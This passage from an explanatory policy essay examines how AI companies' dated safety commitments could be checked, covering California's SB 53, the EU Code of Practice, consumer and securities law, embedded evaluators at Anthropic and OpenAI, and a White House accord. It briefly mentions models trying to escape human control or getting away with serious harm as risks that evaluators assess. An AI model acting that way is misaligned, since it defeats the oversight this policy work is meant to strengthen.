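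The fines are small for companies of this size. Gallagher points out that Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, it would earn $1 million in about 26 minutes. A finding that a company broke the law would also attract customers' and reporters' attention. But someone first has to discover the violation, and SB 53 doesn't require an independent check.

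### What Europe adds

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

Companies can demonstrate compliance by following the EU's Code of Practice. Those that sign its safety chapter must write a framework, assess it at least once a year and give it to the Commission's AI Office. Each update needs a changelog explaining what changed and why. The public may not see all this, because the Code only requires companies to publish a summary, and only when this is needed to assess or reduce serious risks.

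The Code also requires companies to estimate when they expect to have a model in a higher risk tier than any of their existing ones, though they can give a range. The estimate doesn't commit them to any safeguard, but it could help an official spot a problem. If a company expects to reach the next tier in mid-2027 and its safeguards won't be ready until 2028, the official can ask what it plans to do in between.

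### Anthropic's two frameworks

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher calls this document much thinner than the RSP, which remained voluntary, and says it defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them.

Anthropic said at the time that the RSP would continue to describe what it considers best practice, even where that goes beyond or differs from the law. A reasonable argument for keeping the RSP separate from legal requirements is that if every sentence in it could lead to a fine, lawyers would have good reason to remove the ambitious ones, and the public would learn less about what the company is trying to do.

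But two months later Anthropic removed the RSP's most ambitious promise. The separation also made the old promises harder for California to enforce while they lasted. The filters were missing from Anthropic's contractor platforms until April 2026, more than three months after SB 53 took effect. If the RSP had been the legal framework, California could have investigated that gap as a possible violation. It would have a harder case under the actual framework, which attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers.

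The Midas Project argued that state law required OpenAI to follow its detailed Preparedness Framework, so it could accuse the company of breaking the law over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disagreed about what an ambiguous passage meant, but it had to defend its reading on legal grounds. Anthropic, by contrast, can settle a similar argument about the RSP by itself.

### Should the law say what companies must promise?

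Dean Ball, a policy writer and former White House adviser, says it is arguably a strength that SB 53 doesn't prescribe what frameworks must contain. According to Gallagher's summary of his argument, AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should lead.

The history of safety deadlines partly supports Ball. A law ordering every company to solve alignment by July 2027 would not have made the problem easier. Anthropic's researchers found within a few months that one of the checks in their alignment goal duplicated others, and a law requiring that check would have forced them to keep doing it.

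Gallagher accepts that policymakers shouldn't write technical standards but objects to letting companies write the standards that bind them. She suggests copying financial accounting, in which an expert private body writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's cofounder Jack Clark propose instead that a government set the outcomes it wants and that licensed private regulators compete to develop ways of achieving them.

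For deadlines, the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a law could let companies choose their own safety goals and still require them to report whether they met, changed or gave up each goal they published. Officials could ask about this without knowing anything about interpretability.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers developments up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding state bills stalled while those that mirrored industry practice became law. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on transparency and independent evaluation, on 23 July 2026, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants to go further, with minimum federal standards for every covered company's framework and independent checks of compliance (ARI, 2026).

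A federal law could also weaken existing protections. The White House's March 2026 recommendations called for overriding state AI laws, and Gallagher notes that they proposed no federal requirements for safety frameworks in their place. If Congress followed them, companies could be freed from even the limited duty to follow what they publish. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic wants Congress to override state laws only if the federal rules are at least as strict.

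### Can customers or investors sue?

US consumer law bans deceptive claims, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used it against companies that broke privacy promises. In 2004 the FTC settled a case against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' data but then rented it to marketers and rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. The FTC objected to the company applying the new policy to data collected under the old one.

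A company that weakens a safety promise after people have relied on it has done something similar to what Gateway did. But Gateway's customers had given it their own data under the promise, whereas few people subscribe to a chatbot because its maker hopes to solve alignment by 2027. It would therefore be hard to show that the promise affected their decision to subscribe. A company would also have a strong defence if it had called its target a goal and warned that it might fail.

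US securities law generally protects a public company from investor lawsuits over its statements about the future if it adds meaningful warnings, or if investors can't prove that it knew the statements were false. This protection doesn't cover statements made for an initial public offering (IPO), so an AI company preparing to sell shares can't rely on it for those statements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's IPO prospectus, which leaked in September 2026, warned investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors who read this warning would struggle to claim later that Anthropic hid the danger.

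The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused the Brazilian mining company Vale of misleading investors about the safety of its dams before one collapsed in 2019, killing 270 people. Vale paid $55.9 million to settle in 2023. But that case was about the condition of existing dams, which a court can judge more easily than a company's sincerity about a future research result.

Investors also need to have lost money before they can sue, and a company's shares may well rise when it drops an expensive promise to pause. Missed emissions targets had no significant effect on share prices, and there is little reason to expect missed alignment targets to hurt them more. Both kinds of law are therefore more useful against a company that falsely claims to have met a goal than against one that quietly abandons it.

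### What evaluators see inside Anthropic

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to bringing in embedded evaluators, whom he compared to the supervisors that bank regulators place inside banks. In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun doing so with METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment, office space and access to internal tools similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have.

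This goes well beyond METR's earlier arrangement. For a 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR some existing internal documents, answered written questions and let it interview key employees. An evaluator who relies on documents the company selects may not learn about the ones it leaves out.

METR's first embedded assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test results, training, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

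Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing its findings, but it can require redactions in categories set beforehand, and it decides what belongs in them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

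The assessment still revealed that Anthropic's private Risk Report was less definite than the public one, which outsiders couldn't have found. The public version, from August, said that AI had not yet sped up the company's research by a factor of two. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a doubling of the pace of progress. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

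"Not yet by a factor of two" was defensible, but "roughly two" would have told readers much more. A company can also use defensible but uninformative wording about a deadline, for example by calling a project "broadly achieved". An evaluator who has seen the internal version can tell the public how much of the project was achieved.

Redactions should also be less of a problem when an evaluator is judging whether a company met a deadline. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, but METR could report whether Anthropic had finished its central monitoring system without describing how the system works.

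### Can an evaluator be independent?

The most basic objection to METR's role is that Anthropic can end it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges says a financial auditor with such ties would probably have to withdraw.

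METR's published disagreements with Anthropic suggest that it has kept some independence despite these ties. For instance, METR thought it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold. But neither disagreement forced Anthropic to stop a release, and the real test will come when acting on a finding would be expensive for the company. Staffing is also a fair concern. Two and a half people worked for eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's time, to cover a company that was changing quickly.

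Accenture, a consulting company, has more resources and a more obvious conflict of interest. Its embedded evaluators are to attack Anthropic's newest models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Anthropic pays for the evaluation work directly. Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet.

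The two companies were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Accenture's evaluators could still do honest work, but a harsh report could hurt their employer. The federal law Anthropic proposes would require developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and Accenture would presumably not qualify.

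Anthropic announced the arrangement before any general standards for embedded evaluators existed, so it is unclear how much Accenture will be allowed to see and publish, and how much it will have to redact.

OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A long delay could make the assessments less useful for checking deadlines, for example if a verdict on a January goal came out in September.

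### Do evaluators check deadlines?

Amodei's description of the job includes verifying a company's "adherence to safety practices and commitments". That is broad enough to cover the roadmap, but he doesn't mention dated goals. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* focuses on three questions, none of them about checking deadlines: whether models are aligned, whether they could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up research.

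METR may be right to put its limited staff on these questions, which matter more than whether an internal report was three days early. But checking such a report would take little extra work. Someone with access to Anthropic's documents could read the data-retention report, look at its date and tell the public whether it was as comprehensive as Anthropic claimed.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that evaluators are ready to verify much, and writes that companies don't make structured, standardized claims about safety that someone could cleanly confirm or refute. She is right about claims such as "this model won't try to escape human control", for which nobody has a settled test. But many dated deliverables can be checked. For example, an evaluator could largely determine whether Anthropic keeps central records of all its critical AI development work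 by finding out which systems exist and which of them send their records to the central store.

Research goals would still be hard to verify, because even an embedded evaluator wouldn't know how many hidden flaws Anthropic's interpretability team had missed. But the evaluator could check whether the company tried, by comparing the staff and computing power a project received with what its leaders had promised. If METR had been inside OpenAI in 2023, the public might have learned within months that the superalignment team wasn't getting the computing power it was promised, without anyone risking their shares to speak out.

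### The White House Accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The one-page text calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including internal monitoring, outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Kanchwala (2026) explains in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the text refers vaguely to future laws or regulations but creates no legal duties. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

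Press accounts of the accord mention no deadline for any of this. That makes the accord weaker than the Seoul commitments, which were also voluntary but had a deadline that several companies hurried to meet. A company that hasn't hired an outside auditor by 2028 could say it is still working on it. The accord does give Anthropic and OpenAI a reason to keep their embedded evaluators, since dropping them would now break a public promise to a president.

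### What each measure could catch

| Measure | Missed date | Changed definition | Silent drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Only if the date is in the legal framework | Only if the definition is in the framework | Only if the goal is in the framework |
| EU Code of Practice | Only if the date is in the framework | Changes to the framework need a changelog | Only if the goal is in the framework |
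| Consumer and securities law | Unlikely | Possible, if the company misled customers or investors | Unlikely |
| METR at Anthropic | Yes, if it took on the task | Yes, if it took on the task | Yes, if it took on the task |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Depends on the agreed scope | Depends on the agreed scope | Depends on the agreed scope |
| White House Accord | No | No | No |

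Laws and outside evaluators are useful for different goals. If OpenAI doesn't mention its alignment goal in July 2027, anyone will be able to see that, so an outside evaluator with access to the company would add little. The company has no legal duty to say whether it met the goal, and a law could create one. Such a law won't help if Anthropic says in January that it has finished its central monitoring system, because the company will already have answered. An outside evaluator would need to inspect the system to check the claim.

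Lawmakers could require every large developer to list its public safety goals that have deadlines and to report within 90 days of each deadline, with evidence, whether it met the original goal. Companies would still choose what to promise. They would face no penalty for honestly reporting a missed goal, but they would for leaving a goal off the list or making a false claim. An embedded evaluator could then check a random sample of these reports, including some about goals the company said it had met.

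Companies might respond by publishing fewer dates, or by calling their goals aspirations to keep them off the list. Anthropic would have the most to report because it has published the most goals, while a company with no roadmap would have almost nothing to report. Lawmakers could reduce this unfairness by requiring every large developer to publish at least a few dated safety goals each year. That would be a modest exception to Ball's principle, since the companies would still choose the goals. They could choose easy ones, but the list would help people notice.
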